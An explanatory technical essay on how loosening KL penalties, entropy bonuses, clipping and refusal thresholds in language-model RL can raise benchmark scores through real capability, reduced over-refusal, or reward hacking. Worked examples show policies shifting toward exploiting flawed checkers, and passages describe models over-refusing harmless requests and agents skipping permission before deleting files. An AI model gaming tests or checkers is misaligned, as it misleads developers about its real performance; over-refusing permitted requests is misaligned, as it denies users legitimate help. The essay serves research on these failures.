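# When loosening a safety constraint on a language model is a capability gain and when it is an alignment loss

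## The constraints and the possible meanings of a higher score

Developers train large language models to score well on some measure, and they usually add constraints. A penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, a bonus keeps its output varied, a cap limits the size of each training step, and a threshold determines which requests the finished system refuses. Developers often loosen one of these constraints and justify the change with higher benchmark scores. But a higher score can mean that the model is more capable, that it behaves more as its developers intend, or that its safeguards have weakened. Distinguishing these explanations requires first understanding what each constraint does.

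### How the training works

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and draws one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy.

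In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed labelers four continuations of the same passage and asked which was best. They trained a reward model to predict those choices, then used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-2 to produce text that the reward model rated highly. With 5,000 comparisons for a style task, labelers preferred the tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. The reward model's rating is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the human judgment that the developers care about.

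Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check runs the model's program against a set of tests. The algorithm samples several answers to each question, updates the model to make the passing ones more likely, and repeats this on the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times.

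### The KL penalty

Either kind of training can use the same objective, which the algorithm tries to make as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is a frozen earlier model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from it, and the coefficient β sets how heavily that drift is penalized, so a smaller β is a looser constraint. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives the objective for a reward of 1 or 0, where the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer.

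The KL divergence is the sum, over all possible answers, of the new probability times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. After some training, the policy gives A 90% of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or 0.37. With β at 1, the penalty for this shift is 0.37, only slightly less than the 0.40 gain in expected reward. With β at 0.1, the penalty is less than 0.04.

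Now suppose the reference policy gives A only 1% of the time. Getting to 90% produces a KL divergence of 3.82, about ten times as much, because the measure grows steeply when a policy puts weight on answers that the reference almost never gives. At β = 1 that price is far above the 0.89 of extra reward. At β = 0.1 it drops to 0.38 and the shift is well worth making. (The best policy under this objective, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recalls, multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward divided by β.)

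This arithmetic is the same whatever A is. A could be a correct proof that the reference model finds once in a hundred tries, a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected outputs, or a detailed reply to a request that the reference model refuses 99 times in 100. If the scorer rewards these outputs, a lower β reduces the penalty for producing any of them more often.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It acted as an entropy bonus, discussed below, and kept the policy in the range where the reward model's ratings were still valid. In the style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which was necessary because the labelers judged only style. Keeping the ratings valid is the closest of these to a safety purpose, because a policy outside that range can get high ratings for bad text. None of the reasons concerned refusing dangerous requests.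 Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes drifted by quite different amounts, as measured by KL divergence, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL.

The protection the KL penalty gives depends on the reference policy it keeps the model close to. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the penalty limits the size of the change in a policy but not its direction. Under the inequality used in the paper, a KL divergence of 0.02 means that the probability of any fixed set of answers has moved by at most 0.1. So if the reference policy cheats on 2% of tasks, the new one cheats on at most 12%, but if the reference cheats on 40%, the new one could cheat on anywhere from 30% to 50%. The paper also shows that a related penalty, which pulls the ratio between two answers' probabilities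 back to its reference value, can increase errors when the policy has already become better than the reference. Similarly, if a training run starts from a model that never learned to refuse and uses that model as its reference, the penalty has no refusals to preserve.

Many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the penalty. Lambert's explanation is that training runs are now longer and benefit from more exploration, and that automatic checks are harder to over-optimize than reward models. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, states the standard objective and then sets β to zero, following other recent work.

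### Entropy, clipping and refusal

Entropy measures how spread out probabilities are. For two answers at 50% each it is 0.69, and at 90% and 10% it is 0.33. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of this number to the objective. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which predates the use of these methods on chatbots, reports that the bonus improved exploration by discouraging a policy from settling too early on a mediocre course of action. This is an engineering purpose. According to Yang and colleagues, the policy still collapses onto a few answers if the bonus is too small and becomes excessively random if it is too large, though they cite strong results both with and without the bonus. The bonus is harder to set for long written reasoning. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) argues that over thousands of tokens, the bonus amplifies countless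 tokens that had almost no probability and can push the model toward uniform noise.

Low entropy also does not show by itself that something has gone wrong. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that entropy should fall as a policy learns, that a low-entropy policy can be confidently correct, and that a high-entropy one can produce varied but useless answers.

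The clipping range comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO computes the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability under the policy that generated the current batch of answers, and clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band around 1. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 and appeared in a good answer gets no further push once it passes 0.12. Clipping is meant to keep training stable, since very large updates can wreck a model. It limits how fast the model changes more than how far it moves from the reference policy, because the policy used for comparison is updated during training and many small steps can add up to a large change.

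A fixed ratio also restricts rare tokens the most. A token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before the clip applies, while one at 0.9 is barely restricted. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. Lambert notes that developers often take only one training step per batch. In that case, the policy has not yet moved away from the one that generated the batch, so the clip never applies and loosening it changes nothing. DAPO takes 16 steps per batch, so loosening the clip can matter a good deal.

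The refusal threshold, the level of apparent danger above which a system declines a request, is the only constraint here whose main purpose is safety. Within the model, the threshold comes from the examples of refusing and helping in the training data, so no one sets it as a number, though the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation can shift it. A separate classifier, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard, can also screen prompts and responses, and if it produces a score, the operator can choose the cut-off.

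Early chat models often had a misplaced threshold for refusing requests. They would refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a running program, and Claude 2.1 declined a similar question about Python. Lambert traces the balance between safety and helpfulness to both the developers' guidelines for selecting training data and the training method. Developers can reduce such over-refusal by moving the threshold or by improving the model's ability to recognize harmless requests. Signal detection theory, from psychology, measures the threshold as the response criterion c and the ability to tell requests apart as the discriminability d′.

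### What a higher score can mean

A capability gain means that a model can do more tasks correctly when it attempts them, or do them more reliably. An alignment gain is a move toward the behavior its developers legitimately intend, which is to do tasks as meant, help with harmless requests, and decline the requests it should decline. An alignment loss is a move away from that behavior. These changes are on different measures, so a single training run can produce all three. For example, a model might solve harder programming problems after training, stop refusing harmless requests that contain the word "kill", and write code that cheats on the tests.

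Suppose a developer loosens a constraint and a coding model's score rises from 60 of 100 tasks to 70. The model may have learned to solve problems that it couldn't solve before in any number of attempts. Or it could already solve them one time in twenty and now does so nine times in ten. Lambert describes RLVR in roughly this second way, as turning behaviors that rarely worked in the base model into robust ones. Both are capability gains, and a user who asks once will not notice the difference. But the difference matters for deciding whether the constraint was blocking new learning or only the reliable use of old learning. Giving the earlier model many attempts at each problem helps to show which one happened.

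The ten extra passes could also be tasks that the earlier model declined. If they were harmless, such as writing a tool for checking a company's own network, the model has no new skill but has stopped refusing needlessly, which is an alignment gain. If they were requests for working malware, the model has lost a safeguard. The benchmark score is 70 either way, because the tests check only whether the program ran. Safeguards can also lower the score in less obvious ways. A model that works as an agent, taking actions on a computer, may finish more tasks within its time limit once it no longer pauses to ask before deleting files. A safeguard can also disappear without changing the score if no task in the benchmark triggers it.

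The remaining possibility is that the model has learned to exploit the scorer. Suppose 10% of the 60 passes before the change were wrong answers that the tests accepted, and 30% of the 70 passes after it were. The number of correct solutions would then have fallen from 54 to 49 while the score rose by ten. Moya and colleagues produced this pattern in a language model, with the verifier's reward rising as correctness fell. They also prove that the developer cannot detect it from the training record alone, however complete, because the prompts, responses, pass marks and gradients would be identical whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong. The developer therefore needs information from outside the record, for instance from auditing a sample of accepted answers.

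Using human scorers does not solve this problem. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize news articles and online posts, and labelers preferred the models' summaries even to ones written by people. The models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, but the researchers suspected that some labelers also judged accuracy quickly by checking whether sentences were copied. If so, the models had partly learned to satisfy that shortcut. On the news articles, labelers did not prefer the models' summaries to a baseline that copied the first three sentences.

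### Moving along a frontier and shifting it

Many of these disputes are about a trade-off between two measures. The frontier is the set of best attainable combinations of the two for a given method. Ziegler and colleagues plotted an early frontier for a small model whose reward was a classifier's rating of how positive its text was. Because they knew the reward exactly, they could estimate the highest reward possible at each KL divergence from the original model and compare their actual runs with it. Higher divergence allowed more reward, and the text became less natural.

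For example, a system might refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones. Its operator loosens the threshold, and it now refuses 85 of the harmful requests and 8 of the harmless ones. The system has moved along its frontier, giving up some safety for some helpfulness. If the operator had installed a better classifier instead, the system might have refused 95 and 8, and the frontier itself would have shifted. A benchmark of only harmless requests shows the same 12-point improvement in both cases.

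Loosening a constraint with everything else fixed will ordinarily only move a well-tuned system along its frontier, but a badly tuned system can be below its frontier. If an entropy bonus is so large that the model's answers are half-scrambled, cutting the bonus may improve both its mathematics and its refusals. Comparing one tight run with one loose run is not enough to distinguish these cases, so both measures need to be recorded at several settings of the constraint.

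## What theory says a looser constraint can do

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate, before running experiments, how a smaller β would change an ideally trained model.

### The best policy for a given β

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the reference policy's probability of giving response y, q(y) the new policy's probability, and r(y) the reward. The objective is

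Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]

Now build a candidate policy q* by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one:

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[q*(y)/p(y)] + β ln Z. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and what remains is

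β ln Z − β KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is smallest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when q equals q*. So q* is the unique best policy.

Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep the probability ratio they had in the reference policy. If the first earns 1 and the second 0, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and more than 10^43 at β = 0.01.

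### How reward and safety become linked

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, use this formula to work out what happens to safety when the reward measures only success. In their model, a language model first settles on a path, meaning a general route to an answer, and then writes the tokens. Each path has a fixed probability g of success and a fixed probability s of being safe, and training changes only how often the model takes each path. The best policy multiplies each path's reference probability by w = exp(g/β). It follows that

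change in the rate of safe behavior = Cov(s, w) / average of w

where the covariance and the average are both taken under the reference policy. The covariance is positive if the paths with a large w tend to be safe and negative if they tend to be unsafe. Cho and colleagues state the result as an upper limit on the size of the change, but their proof establishes an equality, so it gives the direction too.

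Suppose a coding model does one of three things on each attempt at a task. On 70% of attempts it tries to solve the task honestly, and 30% of those attempts pass the checker. On 5% it exploits a flaw in the checker, and these attempts always pass but count as unsafe. On the other 25% it fails harmlessly. The score is 0.70 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1, or 26%, and 95% of attempts are safe.

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1.35 for honest attempts, 2.72 for exploits and 1 for harmless failures. Multiplying each original probability by its multiplier and dividing by the total gives new probabilities of 71%, 10% and 19%. The score rises to about 32% and safe behavior falls to about 90%. The covariance formula gives the same drop in safe behavior, about 5 points (−0.069 / 1.331). As β gets smaller, the score keeps rising and safe behavior keeps falling.

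| β | Score | From honest solutions | From exploits | Safe behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 26.0% | 21.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 31.5% | 21.3% | 10.2% | 89.8% |
| 0.5 | 39.7% | 20.2% | 19.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.2 | 77.4% | 8.7% | 68.7% | 31.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 0.4% | 98.7% | 1.3% |

Almost none of the improvement at β = 1 comes from honest solutions. As β falls, a path gains probability only while its success rate is above the policy's current average. Honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, so once the average passes 30%, at a β of about 1.3, they start to lose probability and only exploits gain it.

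The outcome depends on the checker at least as much as on β. Lowering β to 0.1 caused an alignment loss with the original checker, but it produces an alignment gain if the developer repairs the checker so that exploits always fail. The score then rises from the reference policy's 21% to 29%, and safe behavior rises from 95% to 99.7%, because only the honest path can pass.

Loosening the constraint can also be a pure capability gain, with safety unchanged. Suppose another model plans its code first on 30% of attempts and passes 80% of those, and writes the code directly on the rest and passes 10%. Either way, it overwrites one of the user's files without asking 5% of the time, and this doesn't affect its score. Success and safety are independent, so the covariance is zero for every β. The score rises from 31% to 42% at β = 1 and to 80% at β = 0.1, while safe behavior stays at 95%.

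Cho and colleagues prove a worst-case limit for cases where success and safety are linked. The rate of safe behavior can change by at most the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of drift. This divergence is the average, under the reference policy, of (r − 1)², where r is the ratio of a path's new probability to its reference probability. In the three-path example, the limit is 0.26 at β = 1, about five times the real change. At β = 0.1 it is 4.3, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1. The limit also exceeds 1 at β = 0.1 for the model that plans its code, although that model's safety does not change.

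The limit is loose because the proof uses only the fact that safety lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the limit by the standard deviation of safety under the reference policy gives a tighter one, which follows from the same inequality. In the three-path example, the tighter limit is 0.058 at β = 1 and 0.937 at β = 0.1, close to the actual changes of 0.052 and 0.937. The KL divergence is a weak early sign of the change, since at β = 1 it is only 0.03 though exploits have doubled.

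Cho and colleagues trained their own models with β at 0.001 and 0.0001. At 0.0001, a one-point difference in success rate between two paths multiplies their relative odds by exp(100). An ideally trained policy would put nearly all its weight on the most successful paths, and the χ² limit would be below 1 only if the reference policy already took those paths more than half the time. They used early stopping, so their models were presumably far from this optimum. They found no overall rise in harmful answers, which independence might explain but the worst-case limit cannot.

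### Whether success and safety are independent

Cho and colleagues argue that independence is plausible when the verifiable reward is well designed, for instance when it is zero outside the tasks it is meant for. On some prompts, independence is almost automatic. A math checker gives 0 to every response to a request for bomb-making instructions, so no response to that prompt is rewarded more than another. On an arithmetic problem, nearly every response is safe, so there is hardly any variation in safety that could be linked to success.

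The assumption is much less plausible when both can vary on the same prompt. This can happen on a coding task with weak tests, or on a live computer system where an agent can finish its task sooner by doing something it doesn't have permission to do. Developers particularly want higher scores on these kinds of tasks.

Even if independence held, the theorem would have another gap, because it treats each prompt separately while a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on math can therefore change how a model answers dangerous requests that were never in the training set, and Cho and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety. The objective averages the reward and the KL penalty over the training prompts only, so whether the model still refuses dangerous requests outside that set depends on how the updates generalize.

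A developer can test the assumption, at least on the training prompts. One way is to sample many responses to each prompt from the reference policy, have someone judge their safety without relying on the checker, and estimate the covariance between safety and exp(success/β). The ordinary correlation between safety and success is not enough, because it reflects only the average success of each group. Suppose every safe path passes half the time, while half of the unsafe paths always pass and the other half never do. Average success is 50% in both groups, so the correlation is zero. But if the reference policy is safe 95% of the time, safe behavior falls to 94% at β = 1 and to 20% at β = 0.1, because the exponential favors the unsafe paths that always pass.

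Rare exploits are even harder to detect with such a test. If the reference policy in the three-path example exploited the checker only once in 10,000 attempts, with harmless failures making up the difference, a sample of 1,000 responses would miss the exploit about nine times in ten. The best policy would use the exploit 13% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99% of the time at β = 0.05. A clean audit of the reference policy is therefore much better evidence about a small loosening than about a large one.

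### What happens with pass-or-fail rewards

The fall to 1% safe behavior depends on treating a path as a unit. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) instead applies the reweighting formula to individual responses. Each response that passes gets the multiplier exp(1/β), and each one that fails gets 1. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with failing responses removed and passing ones kept in their original proportions.

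In the example, 21% of the reference policy's responses are honest solutions that pass and 5% are exploits. Removing the failed responses leaves a policy that produces 81% honest solutions and 19% exploits. It scores 100%, almost the same as the 99% in the table, where very few of the responses were honest solutions.

In the path version, the model can choose to try honestly but cannot make an honest attempt succeed more often. In the response version, it can learn to produce the honest attempts that work, which then pass as reliably as the exploits do. Real training is probably somewhere in between, and where it falls should depend on how hard the task is. If a model can't learn to solve a kind of problem, cheating is the only dependable way to pass, which suggests that a looser penalty is riskier on tasks that are too hard for the model than on tasks it can nearly do.

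Dymetman also relates β to the pass rate it produces. If the reference policy passes with probability A and the developer wants a pass rate of μ, the value needed is

β = 1 / ( ln[μ/(1−μ)] + ln[(1−A)/A] )

Reaching a 90% pass rate requires a β of 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes 50%. If the reference policy already passes 90% of the time, no reward is needed and β is infinite. The same β is therefore quite a different degree of looseness for a weak model than for a strong one, so an ablation that uses one value for both is hard to interpret.

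Many developers of reasoning models now set β to exactly zero, which has a different effect from making it very small. With no penalty, every policy that always passes gets the same maximum score, including the filtered model, a policy that has memorized one correct answer, and a policy that only cheats. Even a tiny penalty would break the tie in favor of the policy closest to the reference, but without one the result depends on the path training takes.

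In practice that tie-break can fail, because a real network may not be able to represent the filtered model. Dymetman shows this with three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before, so it cannot check the rule directly. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them, and ended up nearly twice as far from the filtered model as another policy with the same one-token limit.

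The collapse also occurred with a policy that could represent the filtered model, when training started from the reference policy with a very small β. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β made the collapse much less severe. So how quickly a developer loosens the penalty may matter, as well as how far.

Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction for language models, not a theorem, and is concerned with lost variety rather than safety. But the same reasoning applies to cheating. A short program that exits before the tests run may pass on hundreds of problems, while solving them honestly takes a different program for each. If training favors whatever passes and is easy to represent, the exploit has an advantage that the reweighting formula leaves out.

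The formulas in this area mostly describe where training would end up, but developers usually stop well before that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is about the course of training. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Such measurements could help show whether a real run resembles the path version of the example or the response version.

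### When a tight penalty fails too

So far, a large β has at least kept the damage small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this need not be true if the reward has no upper limit. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true value of a response plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if, under the reference policy, the probability that it exceeds a level t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

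Suppose the error in the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion responses. If a policy produces such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference, its average reward is higher by about 10 or more. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.15. A second policy produces errors above 1,000,000, but only once in 100,000 responses. It gains just as much reward with a KL divergence of 0.0003. Policies that produce even larger errors, even more rarely, can keep the gain with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, and the gain can also be made arbitrarily large. Nearly all their responses are like the reference's, so the true value hardly changes.

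This does not work when the error has a light tail. If the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), for example, both policies have a KL divergence of about 10, because the responses become rarer as fast as their rewards grow.

In the heavy-tailed case, the reweighting formula fails because Z is infinite for every β. There is then no best policy, and raising β does not help. A developer who saw the reward climb while the KL divergence stayed near zero could easily mistake this for an efficient improvement.

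Such policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. Once reward is high and the KL divergence cannot grow, a policy can increase its reward further by making its errors more extreme, and it can offset the added KL divergence by letting its other responses get worse.

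A pass-or-fail reward never exceeds 1, so it cannot have a heavy tail. The result applies to reward models and to open-ended scores such as profit. Capping the score removes the problem, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

They also tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and gained less than 0.03 in average reward. The search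 found no sign of a heavy tail, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule one out.

When the error has light tails, loosening the constraint is sure to increase true value only if the error is also independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these two conditions, true value grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that it has no upper limit itself. The multiplier exp(reward/β) in the reweighting formula splits into one factor for true value and one for error, and because the two are independent, the policy improves in true value as if there were no error. For example, if true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average under the best policy is 1/β, so it rises from 1 to 10 as β falls from 1 to 0.1.

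But Kwa and colleagues believe that real reward models violate this condition. Their evidence is indirect. In earlier experiments, true value fell as optimization continued, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. They also show that weaker conditions are not enough. In one example, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but it varies only for mediocre responses, with a true value between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. The average true value of the responses that reach a required score never exceeds 1, however high the developer sets that score.

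### The case for a χ² penalty

A penalty based on the χ² divergence would be large for the heavy-tailed policies. The χ² divergence is about 100,000 for the policy that seeks errors above 1,000 and about 100 million for the one that seeks errors above 1,000,000. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a response a million times more likely counts as only about 14, whereas the χ² divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Average reward can rise by at most the square root of the χ² divergence times the standard deviation of reward under the reference policy. If that standard deviation is finite, as it is for the 1/t³ tail, a policy with a small χ² divergence cannot have a large gain in average reward.

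Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach the same penalty by considering which responses the training data cover. They study training from a fixed set of human preferences between responses that the reference policy wrote. If the reference policy rarely gives a certain kind of response, the data contain few examples of it, so any reward estimated for it is close to a guess. A policy that moves toward such responses relies on those guesses. Huang and colleagues measure this reliance by the ratio of new to reference probability, averaged over the new policy's responses. This average is exactly 1 plus the χ² divergence.

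Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting bad guesses. Theoretical results for standard KL-based methods require data that covers every policy the method might consider. Huang and colleagues prove that with a χ² penalty, the data only has to cover the good policy that the developer hopes to match. Their algorithm changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

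This protects against errors that come from a lack of data. It protects much less against errors that are common in the data, such as when Ziegler and colleagues' labelers approved of copied sentences. More examples of the same mistaken judgment would only make the reward model more confident in it.

Kwa and colleagues cite a proposal by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) to penalize changes in the situations an agent ends up in, because a penalty on its individual actions can be ineffective. But they add that the heavy-tail problem remains if the new penalty still uses KL divergence.

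In the three-path example, switching from a KL penalty to a χ² penalty modestly improves safety at the same score. The best policy under a χ² penalty multiplies each path's probability by a factor that grows linearly, rather than exponentially, with success and cannot fall below zero. With a coefficient of 0.1, the policy scores 46% and behaves safely 77% of the time, compared with 73% under a KL penalty tuned to give the same score. But the checker still rewards the exploit more than an honest attempt, and once the χ² coefficient falls to 0.0175, the best policy exploits the checker every time.

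## Ablations scored only on capability benchmarks

The formulas describe an ideally trained model, but developers usually rely on more direct evidence. They change a setting, train again, and compare scores on tests of mathematics, science or programming. Several have dropped the KL penalty, some because of such comparisons and others without measuring the effect.

### An argument without a measurement

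*DAPO* (2025) describes an algorithm and open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Its developers justify removing the penalty by arguing that it is unnecessary for models learning to write long chains of reasoning. RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from where it started, they write, but a model learning to reason this way can end up far from its starting point.

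This is reasonable for mathematics, because a model that learns to check its own algebra has to depart from the reference policy on algebra problems. But it doesn't justify letting the model change on every other kind of prompt, or toward every kind of answer that passes the check.

*DAPO* measures the effects of other changes. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model (one that has only been through pretraining), and trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a variant of PPO that samples a group of answers to each question and makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average. This baseline scored 30% on AIME 2024, a contest of 30 difficult mathematics problems. The researchers then added five changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place.

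| Change | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | 1 |
| Skip questions the model gets all right or all wrong | 50 | 8 |

DAPO drops the KL penalty that standard GRPO includes, but its ablation table has no row for that change. If the baseline had the penalty, the effect of removing it is mixed into one of the other rows. If the baseline lacked it, the table doesn't compare training with and without it. Either way, the 20-point gain is not evidence about the penalty. Seventeen of the 20 points came from skipping uninformative questions and handling overlong answers better, neither of which loosens any of the constraints discussed here.

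### Ablations in which removing the penalty helped

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter base model, one trained with the KL penalty subtracted from the reward, one with it added as a separate term in the training loss, and one without it. The model trained without the penalty had the best average on two mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper shows this result as curves, without exact scores. Hu and colleagues also dropped the penalty for practical reasons, because it uses computing power and adds a setting to tune.

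They also used no entropy bonus, and they took only one training step per batch, so the clip never applied. Training was stable without the penalty, the entropy bonus or the clip. The 32-billion-parameter version also did well outside mathematics. It scored 74.4 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.1 for the base model and 69.2 for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Dropping the penalty therefore need not destroy general knowledge, although a 32B run with the penalty would be needed to show whether dropping it did any harm.

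Both of these projects started from base models, which have few refusals for the penalty to preserve. Removing the penalty could do more harm to a model that has already learned to refuse. Hu and colleagues repeated the ablation on an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and again preferred training without the penalty, but they judged those runs by training reward and response length.

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from a 7B model that could already write long chains of reasoning. They trained it for one stage with the KL penalty weight β at 0.001, then continued from the result in two separate runs, one with β still at 0.001 and one with β at 0. In the run that kept the penalty, the KL divergence fell rapidly toward zero and the AIME 2024 score did not improve much. They set β to 0 for all their released models.

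The reference policy in this experiment was the original model, so in the second stage the penalty pulled the policy back toward its state before the first stage. This shows that an outdated reference can be worse than none, but a penalty might not have held the model back if the researchers had reset the reference to the model from the end of the first stage.

A β of 0.001 probably had an effect because the answers were long. KL divergence adds up over tokens, and the original model's answers to AIME problems averaged more than 10,000 tokens. If a real network drifts by 0.05 per token as it learns, the total over 10,000 tokens is 500 and the penalty is 0.5, half the reward for a correct solution, so even a small coefficient can tightly constrain long reasoning. The penalty for the filtered model, which always passes, is much smaller. If the reference policy passes 10% of the time, the filtered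 model's KL divergence from it is ln(10), or about 2.3, and the penalty is 0.0023.

The effect of removing the penalty also depends on the reward. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) compared a β of 0.001 with a β of 0 on Qwen3-1.7B, using several rewards. With a reward for correct answers only, removing the penalty raised the average over five mathematics tests from 53.4 to 54.0. About two-thirds of that gain came from one test of grade-school problems, and accuracy on AIME problems fell slightly.

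With the reward that Han and colleagues had designed, removing the penalty instead lowered the average score from 54.1 to 53.3 and shortened the average answer from 602 tokens to 560. This reward adds a bonus for answers that are much more predictable with the question than without it, which tends to favor short, focused answers. Han and colleagues attribute the lower score to the bonus dominating the correctness reward in this case, which made the answers shorter but less accurate. When they trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B, on the bonus alone, its answers shrank to about 84 tokens and its accuracy dropped from 53% to 21%. As in the theory, loosening the penalty moved the model further toward whatever the reward favored.

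*Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. Its method has a model try several styles of reasoning on each question and trains it on the style that works best. Removing the KL penalty raised the average score over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA from 43.9 to 46.3 for a 1.5B model, and from 45.2 to 47.1 for a 7B model.

These gains come from a small number of answers. Wang and colleagues sampled four answers to each problem, or 120 per AIME exam. Over both exams, the smaller model without the penalty got six more answers right out of 240, and the larger model got five more. Luck in sampling can easily move the score on one exam by about three points, so the result deserves much weight only because scores moved in the same direction across tests and models.

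Their table also shows how a second change can distort an ablation. The runs that removed other parts of the method all kept the KL penalty, but Wang and colleagues compared them with the full method without it. They credited using several reasoning styles with 5.3 points on the smaller model and 2.3 on the larger one. When the full method also keeps the penalty, the differences are only 2.9 and 0.4.

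### Ablations in which it hurt

In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that accepts images and text, to reason about visual mathematics problems, and they tested more than the skill they were training. Without the KL penalty, the model scored 64.1 on MathVista and 38.9 on MathVerse, compared with 60.5 and 37.5 with it. Of the four MathVista skills they list separately, only statistical reasoning differed by more than a point.

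But the model without the penalty did worse on general tests of image understanding, and its performance was less stable during training. Its MathVista score rose quickly and then began to fall, while the penalized model's score kept rising. Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting. A developer who stopped training early and tested only mathematics would have seen only a gain.

Hong and colleagues then reduced the penalty for correct answers to questions that the model usually got wrong, and left it at full strength for incorrect answers. If four of eight attempts at a question fail, the penalty on the correct ones falls to 74% of full strength, and if seven fail, it falls to 29%. This version scored 66.1 on MathVista and 40.1 on MathVerse, better than either the full penalty or none, so the problem with the uniform penalty was where it applied as well as how strong it was.

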